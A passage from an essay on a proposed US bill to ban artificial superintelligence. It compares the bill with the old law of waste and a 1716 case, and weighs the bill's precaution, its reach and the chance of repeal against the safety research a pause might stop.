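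The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much closer to the law of waste. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Proof that a system would cure cancer, or that its risk was one in a million instead of 2%, would not exempt it from the ban. People could still weigh costs and benefits when using permitted AI.

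But the bill goes further than the Lord Chancellor did in 1716. He stopped Lord Barnard from destroying the castle, whereas the bill would forbid people to build something that might cause destruction, much like a rule against storing gunpowder in the castle's cellar. Such a rule makes sense when an accident would be too sudden for anyone to stop, but it also prohibits some things that would have done no harm. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, published in the magazine Reason in November, argued that the ban would cover systems people already use. That month Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

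Absolute priority for safety can require the release of an AI system that removes greater dangers than it creates. Even the full ban would not amount to absolute priority, because the bill would forbid superintelligence in that case too. The bill would also apply only in the United States, so its effect on the total risk would depend partly on what developers elsewhere did.

Congress could repeal the bill's ban if researchers found a way to build these systems safely. The ban would be easier to undo than an AI catastrophe, so the bill could also keep options open. But safety research would have to continue, and a pause on advanced development might stop some of the experiments that would show when it was safe to lift the ban.
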